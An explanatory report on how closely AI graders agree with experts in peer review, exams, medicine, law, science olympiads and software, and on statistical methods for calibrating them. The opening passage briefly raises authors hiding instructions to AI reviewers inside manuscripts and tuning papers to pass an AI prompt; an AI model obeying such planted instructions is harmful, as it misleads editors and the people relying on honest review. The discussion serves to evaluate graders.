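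Helping an author revise a paper is also a different job from deciding whether to publish it. Turner thinks that the rapidPeer results support a larger role for AI in improving papers, but that an accountable person should still decide whether a paper is important enough for a journal. King and Worthington suggest that authors could submit an AI review, produced with the journal's official prompt, along with their paper and their reply to the review. The editor could then run a second AI review with a private prompt and call in human reviewers only when necessary.

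Authors would then write for the AI reviewer. They could revise a paper until the official prompt produced no serious objections, whether or not they had fixed the underlying problems, and the private prompt would only partly prevent this. Some might also hide instructions to the AI in the manuscript, a risk that Klotzbücher and colleagues raise too. In all of these comparisons, authors had no reason to expect an AI grader, so its agreement with experts could be lower once authors know that it will help decide what happens to their papers.

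## Agreement between AI graders and experts in education, medicine, law, science contests and software

Exams usually have a marking scheme, and programming tasks usually have automated tests, so an AI grader has more to check answers against than it does with a research paper. Someone still has to write the scheme or the tests, and experts can disagree about how to apply them.

### A chemistry exam marked by people and by AI

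*Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) describes a trial of an AI grader on the final exam of a general chemistry course at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. Of the 459 students, 296 agreed to take part. The exam had 46 parts worth 60 points, which gave 13,616 handwritten answers to compare. OpenAI's o4-mini read a scan of each page alongside a scan of the marking scheme and awarded points for each part.

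The reference labels were the marks teaching assistants had given during normal grading. For each part, one assistant marked every student's answer, after marking about the first twenty with the instructor. The instructor ruled on unusual answers and audited the results, and students could appeal. This procedure makes the marks consistent, but no two people marked the same answers independently, so the study can't show whether two chemists would have agreed with each other more often than the AI agreed with the assistants.

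The AI gave exactly the same mark as the assistant on 64% of the parts. Their total scores for each student had a correlation of about 0.95 (R² = 0.91). Agreement looks much better on the totals because errors on different parts partly cancel out.

Exact agreement ranged from 80% on the one long written answer to 33% on the one question that required drawing lines on a graph. Many of the AI's mistakes came from misreading pictures. In one sketch of electrons, it counted the arrow on the energy axis as an extra electron and gave a correct answer no points. The assistants made mistakes too. One student seems to have written Ti (titanium) instead of Tl (thallium). The assistant gave full marks and the AI gave no points, which the comparison counts as an error by the AI.

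The AI's scores also varied between runs. When Cvengros and Kortemeyer ran it five times, a student's total typically differed by about 2.2 points between two runs, and 5% of the differences were larger than 5.3 points. A student close to the pass mark could pass in one run and fail in another.

### Sending the doubtful answers to people

In deferral, an AI grader handles the answers it is likely to mark correctly and leaves the rest to people. Cvengros and Kortemeyer tested a simple rule in which the AI's mark stands if it awards at least a chosen share of the available points, and a person marks the answer otherwise. With a threshold of 50%, an AI mark of 1.5 out of 2 would stand, while an answer given 0.5 out of 2 would go to an assistant.

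The rule ignores how confident the AI claims to be. It relies on earlier findings that AI graders fail correct answers more often than they pass wrong ones, so their low marks are the ones to distrust. This table converts the study's percentages into numbers per 100 answers:

| Threshold | Marked by AI | Marked by people | AI marks too low by more than 0.25 points | AI marks too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
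| None | 100 | 0 | 15 | 14 |
| 10% of the credit | 59 | 41 | 7 | 14 |
| 50% | 47 | 53 | 3 | 12 |
| 80% | 28 | 72 | 0 | 6 |
| Full credit only | 27 | 73 | 0 | 5 |

With a threshold of 10%, people check the 41 answers to which the AI gave little or no credit, which removes about half of the seriously low marks. Raising the threshold to 50% adds 12 answers and removes about four more of these errors. About a third of those 12 answers had a seriously low mark, compared with a fifth of the first 41, so checking them was the best use of the assistants' time.

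The rule is much less effective against generous marks. At 50%, 12 of the original 14 remain, and students rarely appeal a mark that is too high. In one case the AI gave full marks for a reaction equation whose electric charges didn't balance. A department that uses this rule should also have people mark a random sample of the answers that the AI accepts.

Cvengros and Kortemeyer tried another filter that looks for surprising marks. It estimates each student's ability θ, and each part's difficulty b and discrimination a (how sharply the part separates strong students from weak ones). The expected share of the credit is then

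p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If a is 1 and the student's ability is 2 units above the difficulty, p is 88%. An AI mark of 25% would be 63 percentage points lower, so a person would check it. With a permitted gap of 50 points, 85% of the answers kept their AI marks. But the AI's exact agreement with the assistants on those answers was still 64%, so the filter did little to find wrong marks on individual parts. It would also be hard to defend to students, because it is more likely to flag the mark when a weak student solves a difficult problem, and it misses wrong marks that fit a student's record.

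Deferring half the answers to the assistants would cost more than ordinary marking once scanning is included. The assistants' work on these 296 exams cost about $2,250. Having them mark half the answers would bring the total to about $1,225, including $100 for the AI, but senior staff also spent $1,400 worth of time on scanning. Cheaper scanning would make the AI scheme less expensive than ordinary marking, although the answers left for people may take longer than average to mark.

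The researchers applied these rules to answers that people had already marked, so every student received a human mark. They didn't test how well assistants would work if they saw only the answers the AI had rejected.

### Choosing the better of two pieces of writing

No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, first asked AI models to mark each piece of writing, but the models made baffling errors. It then had them read two pieces and choose the better one. A statistical model combines many such choices into a score for every piece, as a chess rating combines the results of many games.

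*AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, by the company No More Marking, covers about 70,000 pieces of writing by pupils at 177 UK secondary schools. The company recommends that AI make 90% of the choices between two pieces and teachers 10%, and most of the schools did this. Teachers made 133,983 choices, and the AI agreed with 83% of them. Guessing would give 50%, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66. The company says 83% is similar to the usual agreement between people in its projects, but doesn't give the human figure.

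Most of the disagreements were about pieces of similar quality. On a scale from about 300 to 700, half involved pieces no more than 15 points apart, and only 324 involved a gap of more than 80 points. In the largest disagreement, a teacher had rejected a good piece in handwriting that was hard to read. The company says that all the very large disagreements it has found were human errors.

That is good evidence that the AI can catch a teacher's slip, but weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the scale comes mostly from AI choices. If the AI overrated neat but empty essays, those essays would get high scores, and a teacher who preferred a messier but better one would seem mistaken. Checking the largest disagreements also can't reveal a fault that the AI and the teachers share. Teachers make 10% of the choices, which is enough to show that something has gone wrong but not enough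 to correct the scores much. No More Marking sells this service, so an independent check would be worth more than its own.

### When the human yardstick is a nonexpert

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, compares AI graders with human non-experts. The researchers tested five ways of instructing an AI grader on four sets of work that experts had already scored: persuasive essays, two kinds of biology task, and attempts to get harmful answers out of AI models. They measured the average gap between the AI's and the experts' scores as a share of the scoring scale.

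The simplest method, giving the AI the whole marking scheme in one instruction, did best. It cut the average gap by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the researchers' baseline AI graders. Splitting the scheme into separate criteria consistently did worse, as did having an AI rewrite the instructions.

In several cases the best AI grader matched the experts' scores at least as closely as nonexpert human graders did, at less than a thousandth of the cost. This supports replacing nonexperts with AI, as Dev and colleagues recommend, but it is much weaker evidence for replacing experts. If nonexperts miss the experts' scores by 20% of the scale and a second expert would miss them by 10%, an AI that misses by 15% is better than the nonexperts but still clearly worse than another expert. The nonexpert scores also came from a small pilot. Dev and colleagues advise people who build such tests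 to check their AI graders against experts before using them.

### What England's exam regulator requires

Ofqual regulates school and vocational qualifications in England. Its working paper *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026) explains that using AI as the only marker breaks Ofqual's rules, which require human judgement in marking decisions. In a blog post about the paper, Ofqual (2026) called AI "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking, but promising for training markers and checking their work.

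When AI checks markers, a person marks first and the AI flags marks that look wrong. If the AI misses an error, the student is no worse off than before, and if it raises a false alarm, the exam board spends some time on a second look. Where AI is the main marker, Williamson considers having people mark all the answers again, mark only some, or monitor the overall statistics. The ETH threshold, an example of the second option, would leave the AI as the sole marker of 47% of the answers, so it would presumably break the current rules even though people would mark more than half.

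Williamson also argues that agreement with human marks isn't enough to show that an AI grader is valid. For example, an AI might predict essay marks well from length and vocabulary, because good writers tend to write more, but its predictions would get worse once students found out and padded their essays. Williamson warns that an AI's stated confidence may not match its accuracy, which is a problem for any exam that uses confidence to decide which answers people should mark. Over time, examiners who mark less may lose the expertise they need to check the AI.

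### Medicine: many studies with few checkers

Li and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that used AI graders in healthcare, mostly to score the output of other AI systems. Thirteen had no human evaluators. The median was two evaluators per study, or three among the 36 studies that had any. Only five studies had 20 or more. Six didn't state the experts' qualifications.

A study with two evaluators has only one pair to compare, and those two may share local habits or disagree unusually often. Adding cases doesn't solve either problem, because the same two people grade them.

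HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer health questions, had 262 physicians for 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations per physician. A panel that large brings in many specialties and viewpoints, but it doesn't mean that hundreds of doctors judged each answer.

Li and colleagues report agreement on HealthBench as a macro F1. For each possible verdict, such as "the answer meets this criterion", F1 combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average across verdicts, so it penalises a grader that ignores the rarer one. If 70% of answers meet a criterion, a program that always says "met" gets an F1 of 0.82 for "met" and 0 for "not met", for a macro F1 of 0.41. Macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between AI models and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between pairs of physicians.

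AI graders agreed with experts much more closely on structured documentation, such as checking that a clinical note is complete (0.82 to 0.93), than on complex reasoning (0.47 to 0.71). These ranges mix different measures, so small differences between them mean little.

AI graders that resemble the systems they grade are particularly risky in medicine. Of the 49 studies, 27 used only OpenAI's GPT models as graders. If a GPT model recommends an outdated dose and a GPT grader has learnt the same dose, the grader will approve it. A doctor would catch the mistake only if she knew the current dose and took the time to check.

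### Law: criteria and whole answers

Lawyers often disagree about how good a legal argument is, so researchers have tried to give them something narrower to judge. PRBench, a set of 1,100 law and finance questions, has 10 to 30 criteria for each question. Each criterion describes one thing a good answer should or shouldn't contain and has a weight from −10 to 10.

To test AI graders, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had two experts and several AI models decide which criteria the answers to 101 questions met. The answers came from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

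| Grader | Average kappa with the experts | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini score slightly higher than the second expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, so the results are best read as a tie. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

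These figures weight every criterion equally, but misjudging a criterion worth 10 points changes an answer's final score ten times as much as misjudging one worth 1 point. Two graders with the same kappa could therefore give quite different scores if one makes its mistakes on the essential criteria. The experts also applied criteria that other experts had written and checked. Without those criteria, two lawyers would have had to decide for themselves what a good answer should contain, and would probably have agreed less.

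*BenGER*, by Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), tested AI grading of whole answers to German law exams. The researchers picked three solutions to each of 15 exam problems (45 in total), one written by a person alone, one by another person with AI help, and one by an AI. Five reviewers shared the blind grading so that each solution got three independent marks out of 100, based on ten criteria.

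The highest and lowest of the three marks for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average. The AI grader, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points, and was neither stricter nor more generous overall. Its agreement with the reviewers on whether a solution should pass had a kappa of 0.60. Since the pass mark is 50 points, an error of 10.8 points could easily change whether a borderline solution passes, but matters little for an excellent one.

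The AI's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, for which Nagl and colleagues give a reliability of 0.84. If that reliability is for an average of three reviewers, the correlation between two individual reviewers would be roughly 0.64. The adjustment used for The Unjournal's evaluators would then put the correlation between the AI and a single reviewer at about 0.66. By this estimate, the AI agreed with individual reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other.

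The AI grader did worse on the AI-written solutions, where its scores had a correlation of only 0.64 with the reviewers' average. In a formal test of whether it could replace a reviewer, it passed on the human-written solutions but not on the AI-written ones. A check that used only students' exams is therefore not enough for a company that wants to grade AI-written legal advice. But 15 AI-written solutions are too few to say how large the difference is.

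### Olympiad medallists as a source of reference labels

International science olympiads publish marking schemes that give credit for each correct step. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) used them to build *ScienceArena*, a test of AI models on 13 physics, chemistry and biology contests. They recruited two olympiad gold medallists for each subject to provide the reference labels.

The medallists graded answers by five AI models to the 2025 international physics and chemistry olympiads. The researchers then built a grader that works in several steps:

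1. An AI model receives the question, the official solution, the marking scheme and the answer to be graded.
2. It gives a score for each part and cites the evidence in the answer.
3. A program checks that the scores are possible and adds them up.

With either of two Gemini models as the grader, each of the five AI models got a total within one point of the medallists' total on both exams, which were worth 30 and 60 points. Zhao and colleagues then used the grader on newer models and other contests without asking the medallists to mark everything again. The expensive expert marking mostly happens once, and each new model adds only the cost of running the grader.

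Even a one-point difference in grading can decide a medal. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.71 on the chemistry exam when the medallists graded it, just above the gold threshold of 36.6, so a grader half a point stricter would have given it silver.

The agreement may also be overstated, because Zhao and colleagues refined the grader, partly with the medallists' own explanations, until it matched the medallists on these same answers. A fairer test would have medallists grade answers that weren't used in the refinement, preferably from a different contest. The totals also hide some errors on individual questions, where the two Gemini graders differed from each other by an average of 9.3% of the available marks, although both came within a point of the medallists overall.

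The two medallists for each subject graded together and settled on one score. Discussion probably caught some careless mistakes, but grading together left no record of how often they disagreed before discussing. If they had first graded separately, the study would have had both a careful reference label and a measure of agreement between the human graders.

### Software: tests as graders

Programmers can often check code by running automated tests, without an expert or an AI grader. Unlike the ETH grader's marks, the test results are the same every time, though they can be consistently wrong.

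SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that uses tests to grade an AI model's code. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the set was no longer a good measure of coding ability. It had audited the 138 problems that AI models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set.

OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The two faults can reinforce each other. A test that accepts only the function name the original programmer chose will fail a model that solves the problem using a different name, but pass one that reproduces the original code from its training data.

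The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed. Auditing failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it can't find tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. Code can also pass every test and still be so hard to read that the project's maintainers would reject it. To measure how often that happens, at least two maintainers would have to review each piece in a random sample of code that passed.

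### Why the figures differ

| Study | What counts as right | Who checked | Agreement between people | Agreement between AI and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cvengros and Kortemeyer, chemistry exam | Marks given under a detailed scheme | 16 teaching assistants, one for each part | Not measured | 64% exact matches on parts, correlation of 0.95 on totals |
| No More Marking, school writing | A teacher's choice between two pieces | Teachers at 177 schools | "Similar" to the AI's | 83% |
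| Dev and colleagues, essays and other tasks | Scores that experts had given | A small group of nonexperts | Nonexperts compared with experts only | As good as the nonexperts or better in several cases |
| HealthBench, health answers | Physicians' verdicts | 262 physicians in all | Macro F1 of 0.57 to 0.73 | Macro F1 of 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Akyürek and colleagues, law and finance | Experts' verdicts on each criterion | Two experts, 101 questions | Kappa of 0.59 | Kappa of 0.54 to 0.61 |
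| Nagl and colleagues, German law exams | Blind marks out of 100 | Three of five reviewers for each solution | Correlation of about 0.64 (estimated) | Correlation of about 0.66 (estimated) |
| Zhao and colleagues, science olympiads | Marks given under the official scheme | Two medallists per subject, grading together | Not measured | Within one point on totals |
| SWE-bench Verified, software | Passing the tests | OpenAI's audit of 138 problems | Not measured | At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests |

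The studies measure agreement in different ways, so their numbers can't be used to rank the fields or to conclude that AI grades chemistry better than law. In the chemistry study, the same marks gave 64% for parts and 0.95 for totals. Of the two kappas of about 0.60 in law, one measures agreement on single criteria and the other measures agreement on whether a whole solution passes.

Agreement depends a great deal on the marking scheme. Within medicine, it was much higher on structured documentation than on complex reasoning, and this gap was larger than any these studies show between medicine and law. Exact agreement is also easier to reach when there are fewer possible marks. In the ETH exam, it was highest on the long answer, which had only five possible marks, while the multiple-choice questions had 20 between them.

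Agreement also depends on which items the researchers choose. Suppose essay quality has a standard deviation of 20 points and each grader's error has a standard deviation of 10. Two graders' marks then correlate at 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.80. If the researchers keep only essays of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation falls to 0.50. Similarly, No More Marking's 83% would rise if more of the pairs matched a strong piece with a weak one.

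The number of graders also affects how closely they appear to agree, because larger groups tend to produce a wider range of marks. Nagl and colleagues compare their three *BenGER* reviewers with an earlier study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked 15 German law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average in Hufeld's study and 5.2 in *BenGER*. If marks follow a bell curve, these ranges correspond to standard deviations of about 1.7 points in Hufeld's study and 3.1 in *BenGER*. The *BenGER* reviewers therefore disagreed almost twice as much despite their narrower range, perhaps because their exams were harder than Hufeld's beginner-level ones.

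Some differences probably come from the subject. Chemistry often requires drawings, and AI handled these poorly in two separate studies. The ETH grader misread sketches and graphs, and Zhao and colleagues found that answers about molecular structures were the hardest to grade. This may improve as models get better at reading images, and o4-mini was already an old model by late 2026.

Experts are likely to disagree for longer over legal arguments and difficult diagnoses than over errors they can easily check. If one chemist points out that an equation doesn't balance, the other can check it and change the mark. But two lawyers can read the same argument carefully, understand each other's objections, and still mark it differently.

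## Calibrating an AI grader with a small number of expert judgements

An AI grader that disagrees with experts can still be useful if the department knows how often it is wrong and in which direction. Calibration uses a small set of expert judgements to correct the AI's output. Correcting an average, such as the share of answers that deserve to pass, is much easier than correcting one student's mark. If an AI grader wrongly passes ten students and wrongly fails ten others, the overall pass rate is still correct, but 20 students have the wrong result.

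Every correction described here needs blind reference labels, because copied marks hide some of the AI's errors and make the correction too small.

### Correcting an average

Suppose the chemistry department's AI grader marks 1,000 answers and passes 72% of them. The department picks another 100 answers at random from the same exam and has both the AI and its specialists mark them:

| | Expert: pass | Expert: fail | Total |
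|---|---|---|---|
| AI: pass | 56 | 16 | 72 |
| AI: fail | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The AI passed 12 more answers than the experts did, because it made 16 false passes and only four false fails. If it was equally generous on the other 1,000 answers, the department should subtract 12 points from 72%, which gives 60%. This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI):

corrected average = AI's average on unchecked items − average of (AI's mark − expert's mark) on checked items

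The AI's average score on the unchecked items is the true average plus the AI's average error. The checked items give an estimate of that error, and subtracting it from the AI's average gives an estimate of the true average. This works however inaccurate the AI is, and for marks out of ten as well as for passes and fails, as long as the checked items are a random sample of the same work.

For pass or fail marks, the variance of the corrected average is

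p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here p is the AI's pass rate, n is the number of unchecked items, m is the number of checked items, d is the share of checked items on which the AI and the expert disagree, and b is the AI's excess pass rate. The example gives 0.72 × 0.28/1,000 + (0.20 − 0.0144)/100 = 0.00206. The standard error is the square root of 0.00206, or 4.5 percentage points.

The 100 expert labels alone would also have given 60%, with a standard error of 4.9 points. Reducing that to 4.5 points with experts alone would take about 117 labels, so the AI's 1,000 marks add about as much precision as 17 more expert labels. Even a million AI marks would only reduce the standard error to 4.3 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 checked answers.

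### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An older method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, uses two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the AI passes, here 56 of 60, or 93.3%. Specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it fails, here 24 of 40, or 60%. If the true pass rate is θ, the AI's pass rate should be

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

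Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.72 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.933 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.32/0.533, or 60% again.

The two methods' estimates agree, but their precision differs. Under the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a standard error of 7.3 points. The department would get a more precise estimate from its 100 expert labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen method divides by 0.533, which nearly doubles any error in the numerator, and its specificity is estimated from only 40 answers. If the AI had failed 26 of those 40 instead of 24, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would have risen by 3.4 points and the PPI estimate by 2.

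The formula's denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J and its confidence interval with every corrected result, because a low J makes the corrected figures unstable.

Rogan-Gladen's one real advantage is that the checked answers don't need to contain the same mix of good and bad work as the unchecked ones. Suppose the department's only expert labels come from last year's exam, on which 90% of answers deserved to pass. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the AI would have passed 88% of those answers, two points too few. PPI would then add two points to this year's 72% to get 74%, while Rogan-Gladen would still give 60%. But this relies on the AI's sensitivity and specificity being the same in both years.

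### How many expert labels an AI can save

Plain PPI treats an AI pass as if it were an expert pass and then corrects the total. The AI's marks deserve less trust than that. In the example, 78% of the answers that the AI passed were good (56 of 72), as were 14% of those it failed (4 of 28). A tuned version of the method, called PPI++, starts from the experts' average and adjusts it by a fraction λ of what the AI's marks suggest:

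corrected average = experts' average on checked items + λ × (AI's average on unchecked items − AI's average on checked items)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI's marks. The best value here is about 0.58, which lowers the standard error to 4.1 points. The AI's marks are then worth about 44 expert labels instead of 17.

With the best λ, the saving depends on ρ², the square of the correlation between the AI's marks and the experts'. Each expert label is worth

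1 / (1 − ρ² × n/(n + m))

labels without the AI. In the example ρ² is 0.34. This table shows the most that 100 expert labels can be worth, however many items the AI marks:

| ρ² | 100 expert labels are worth at most |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 |
| 0.4 | 167 |
| 0.6 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests that an AI grader is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2. The chemistry department's grader falls between these thresholds, although it agrees with the experts on 80% of answers. Arawjo's software does not report corrected results from fewer than 15 expert labels.

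When there are plenty of labels, a different estimator won't overcome this limit. Chen and colleagues show that for pass or fail marks and a random sample, tuned PPI has the lowest large-sample variance of any estimator in a very broad class.

The ceiling is especially low when the pass rate is at least as high as the AI's grading accuracy. Suppose the true pass rate is θ, which is above 50%, and the AI does better than chance but its accuracy is at most θ. Then ρ² can't exceed (2θ − 1)/(2θ), and each expert label is worth at most 2θ labels, so the AI saves less than half of the expert work. If 90% of answers are good and the AI marks 90% of them correctly, 100 expert labels are worth at most 180, and they reach that maximum only if all of the AI's mistakes are false fails. If half of the mistakes are false passes, the 100 labels are worth about 125.

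This limit matters most to companies that test their newest AI model with a grader that is no better than the model. It doesn't apply to the chemistry example, where the AI grader grades 80% of answers correctly and only 60% of answers deserve to pass.

### How the estimators compared in 2026

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data, with 2,000 items, 20 to 200 expert labels, and an AI whose sensitivity and specificity were between 60% and 80%. The confidence intervals from tuned PPI were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When the AI's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI.

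They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted how people had voted in contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Chen and colleagues used a random 10% of the votes in each contest (about 41 to 49) for calibration, and repeated this 1,000 times. In several of the comparisons, the 90% interval from the uncorrected AI marks never contained the true win rate. The corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should or more often, but their widths differed a great deal:

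| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Tuned PPI and two equivalent methods | 27 to 30 percentage points |
| Plain PPI | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 |

By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes without any AI would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points. The correction prevented a badly wrong answer, but these AI graders don't seem to have reduced the number of human votes needed. Their J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so they could have reduced it only slightly.

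With very few expert labels, a method can do better by accepting a small bias. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the AI's error rates together, and limit the error rates to a range that is plausible given the expert labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. Estimating the rates separately for items with different levels of AI confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. A 30% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller, which is useful but won't make up for a poor grader. The gains were largest when there were fewest labels.

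Arawjo's simulations suggest that researchers should apply the correction even when the AI agrees closely with a few human raters, though many skip it in that case. In comparisons of two groups using uncorrected numerical scores, the risk of a false positive is highest when agreement is almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent grader's scores contain little random noise to mask its bias. If the grader slightly prefers the style of essays written with one of two tools, that preference will appear in a large study as a highly significant difference in quality.

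### Correcting single marks

Subtracting 12 points from the pass rate doesn't tell the department which 16 of the 72 passes were wrong. To correct individual marks, it can use regression to predict what an expert would say from what the AI said. In the simplest version, the AI gives a probability that an answer is correct, and the department fits two numbers, a and b, to the expert labels:

log odds that an expert passes the answer = a × (log odds according to the AI) + b

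Suppose a is 0.5 and b is −0.6. When the AI gives an answer a 99% chance of being correct, the corrected chance is about 85%. A 90% chance becomes 62%, and a 50% chance becomes 35%. The department could then send every answer with a corrected chance between, say, 20% and 80% to a specialist.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, extend this idea to marks on a scale. Their method, Bridge, assumes that human and AI marks both depend on an underlying quality score, and that the AI's score may also shift with features such as length. It works in three steps:

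1. For each item, find the probability that the AI gives each possible mark. Some models report these probabilities directly. With others, the researcher can run the grader many times and count the marks (Maia Polo and colleagues took 50 samples).
2. Convert the probabilities into a single AI score for the item.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the human mark from the AI score and, if there are enough labels, from the other features.

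Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six AI graders and between 20 and 320 human labels. On both datasets, the corrected marks were more accurate than the raw ones and gave more reliable probabilities. Even the version without extra features, which has very little to estimate, helped. Showing the AI some of the human labels as examples worked less well than the regression. Twenty labels can therefore be enough to improve on raw marks, but an exam requires more than that improvement. The labels in one dataset were also votes by ordinary users, not expert marks.

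With more labels, the regression can show where the AI and people differ. All six graders gave longer answers lower marks than people did, contrary to the common belief that AI graders favour length. On Chatbot Arena, people also gave more credit than the graders did for creative and engaging answers. The researchers found no significant differences on Chatbot Arena's technical questions, though that sample was smaller. These are associations, so they don't prove that adding words to an answer would raise its human mark.

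A regression on the AI's score alone can't change the AI's ranking of the answers. If the AI scores the weaker of two essays higher, that essay will still have the higher mark after correction. Only additional information, such as the essays' length or a second AI grader's scores, can reverse the order.

However, calibrating more graders takes more expert labels. Seven graders that each vote pass or fail can produce 128 different patterns of votes, so 100 labels can't cover every pattern. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared simple weighted combinations of graders with a table that has an entry for every pattern of votes. On real data, the simple combinations had lower error in 16 of 20 tests, and the difference was clear in 11 of those. The table was more useful on artificial data in which the right answer depended on how six graders' votes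 combined. Its error fell sharply there once the labels covered all the patterns that came up.

The department also needs to set aside some labels to test the correction. If it fits the correction to 70 answers and tests it on the other 30, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is too large to choose between similar corrections.

Weak graders can still be worth including. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, points out that a grader that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one right 70% of the time, because its votes can be reversed. On four benchmarks, calibrated probabilities were better with all the available AI graders than with only the five most accurate. But Li used half of each benchmark for calibration, which took at least 175 labels and sometimes more than 900. The results also need an independent check because they are surprisingly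 good. On JudgeBench, the combined graders in effect gave the right answer a probability of about 98%, although Fiedler notes that single graders have ranged from near chance to about 80% accuracy.

### When an AI may replace an expert

Good calibration doesn't show whether the AI can replace one of the experts. To test this on their German law exams, Nagl and colleagues used the alternative annotator test, which they credit to Calderon and colleagues. The test needs at least three experts who have marked the same items.

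The test leaves out one expert at a time. It measures how often the AI's mark is at least as close to the remaining experts' marks as the omitted expert's is, and how often the reverse holds. Because the AI is cheaper, the person running the test subtracts an allowance from the expert's result. The AI passes if, after this adjustment, it does better than at least half of the experts by more than chance would explain.

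For example, suppose the AI is at least as close as chemist A on 75% of answers, and chemist A is at least as close as the AI on 80% (ties count for both). An allowance of 15 points lowers the chemist's 80% to 65%, so the AI wins if there are enough answers to rule out chance. Without the allowance, the AI would lose. Because the allowance can change the outcome, the department should fix it before seeing any results.

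Two of the six AI graders that Nagl and colleagues tried, each from a different company, passed the test on solutions written by people. An AI that passes may still need calibrating. If it gives every answer three points too many, its scores can be closer to the other experts' scores than an erratic expert's are, but it can still pass students who should fail.

### When two-thirds of the labels are missing

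All of these methods assume that the checked answers represent the rest. Suppose the department had to send out 300 randomly chosen answers to get its 100 expert labels, and the AI passed 72% of both the returned and the unreturned answers. Its pass rate was 12 points too high on the returned answers, as before, but 30 points too high on the other 200, perhaps because the specialists in the hardest topics were too busy to reply.

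The true pass rate is then 60% for a third of the answers and 42% for the rest, or 48% overall. The department doesn't know this and reports 60%, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 69%. The truth lies outside the interval. In general,

nonresponse bias = share missing × (AI's excess on missing items − AI's excess on returned items)

Here that is 2/3 × 18, or 12 points. If experts returned 400 labels instead of 100, with the same response pattern, the interval would shrink to about 55% to 65%, which would make the department more confident in the wrong figure.

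If specialists choose which answers to check, they may choose the easy ones. It is better to ask them to accept first, and then assign each of them a random batch from the topics they know. A specialist who refuses before she sees her batch can't be refusing because the answers are hard. The department should give her batch to someone else qualified in the topic, and not replace it with easier answers. Random assignment doesn't help if a topic has no willing specialist, or if the people who accept mark more generously than the people who refuse.

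**Follow-up.** After the deadline, the department can pick 40 of the 200 missing answers at random and put all its effort into getting those checked. It could telephone the specialists, extend the deadline or offer a much higher fee than it could afford for all 200. If the AI's excess on these 40 is 30 points, the department weights the two groups by their share of the original sample:

1/3 × 12 + 2/3 × 30 = 24 points

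The corrected pass rate is 72 − 24 = 48%. If the AI makes 33 false passes and 3 false fails per 100 missing answers, the standard error is about 5.8 points. This is larger than the original 4.5, but the estimate is no longer biased. Forty persistent follow-ups are therefore more useful than 300 additional labels from people who reply easily. If only 20 of the 40 get a reply, some bias remains.

The department can also give more weight to the kinds of answers that are under-represented among those the specialists returned. Suppose half of the 300 answers were on easy topics and half on hard ones, and specialists returned 75 of the easy ones and 25 of the hard ones. The AI's excess was 6 points on the returned easy answers and 30 on the returned hard ones, for an unweighted average of 12. Weighting easy and hard topics equally raises the average to 18 and lowers the corrected pass rate from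 60% to 54%.

That removes half of the bias. The rest remains because, within each topic, the AI did worse on the missing answers than on the returned ones, and weighting by topic can't correct for this. Weighting also makes the result less precise. Because the 25 hard answers now count for as much as the 75 easy ones, the 100 labels give about the same precision as 75 equally weighted ones.

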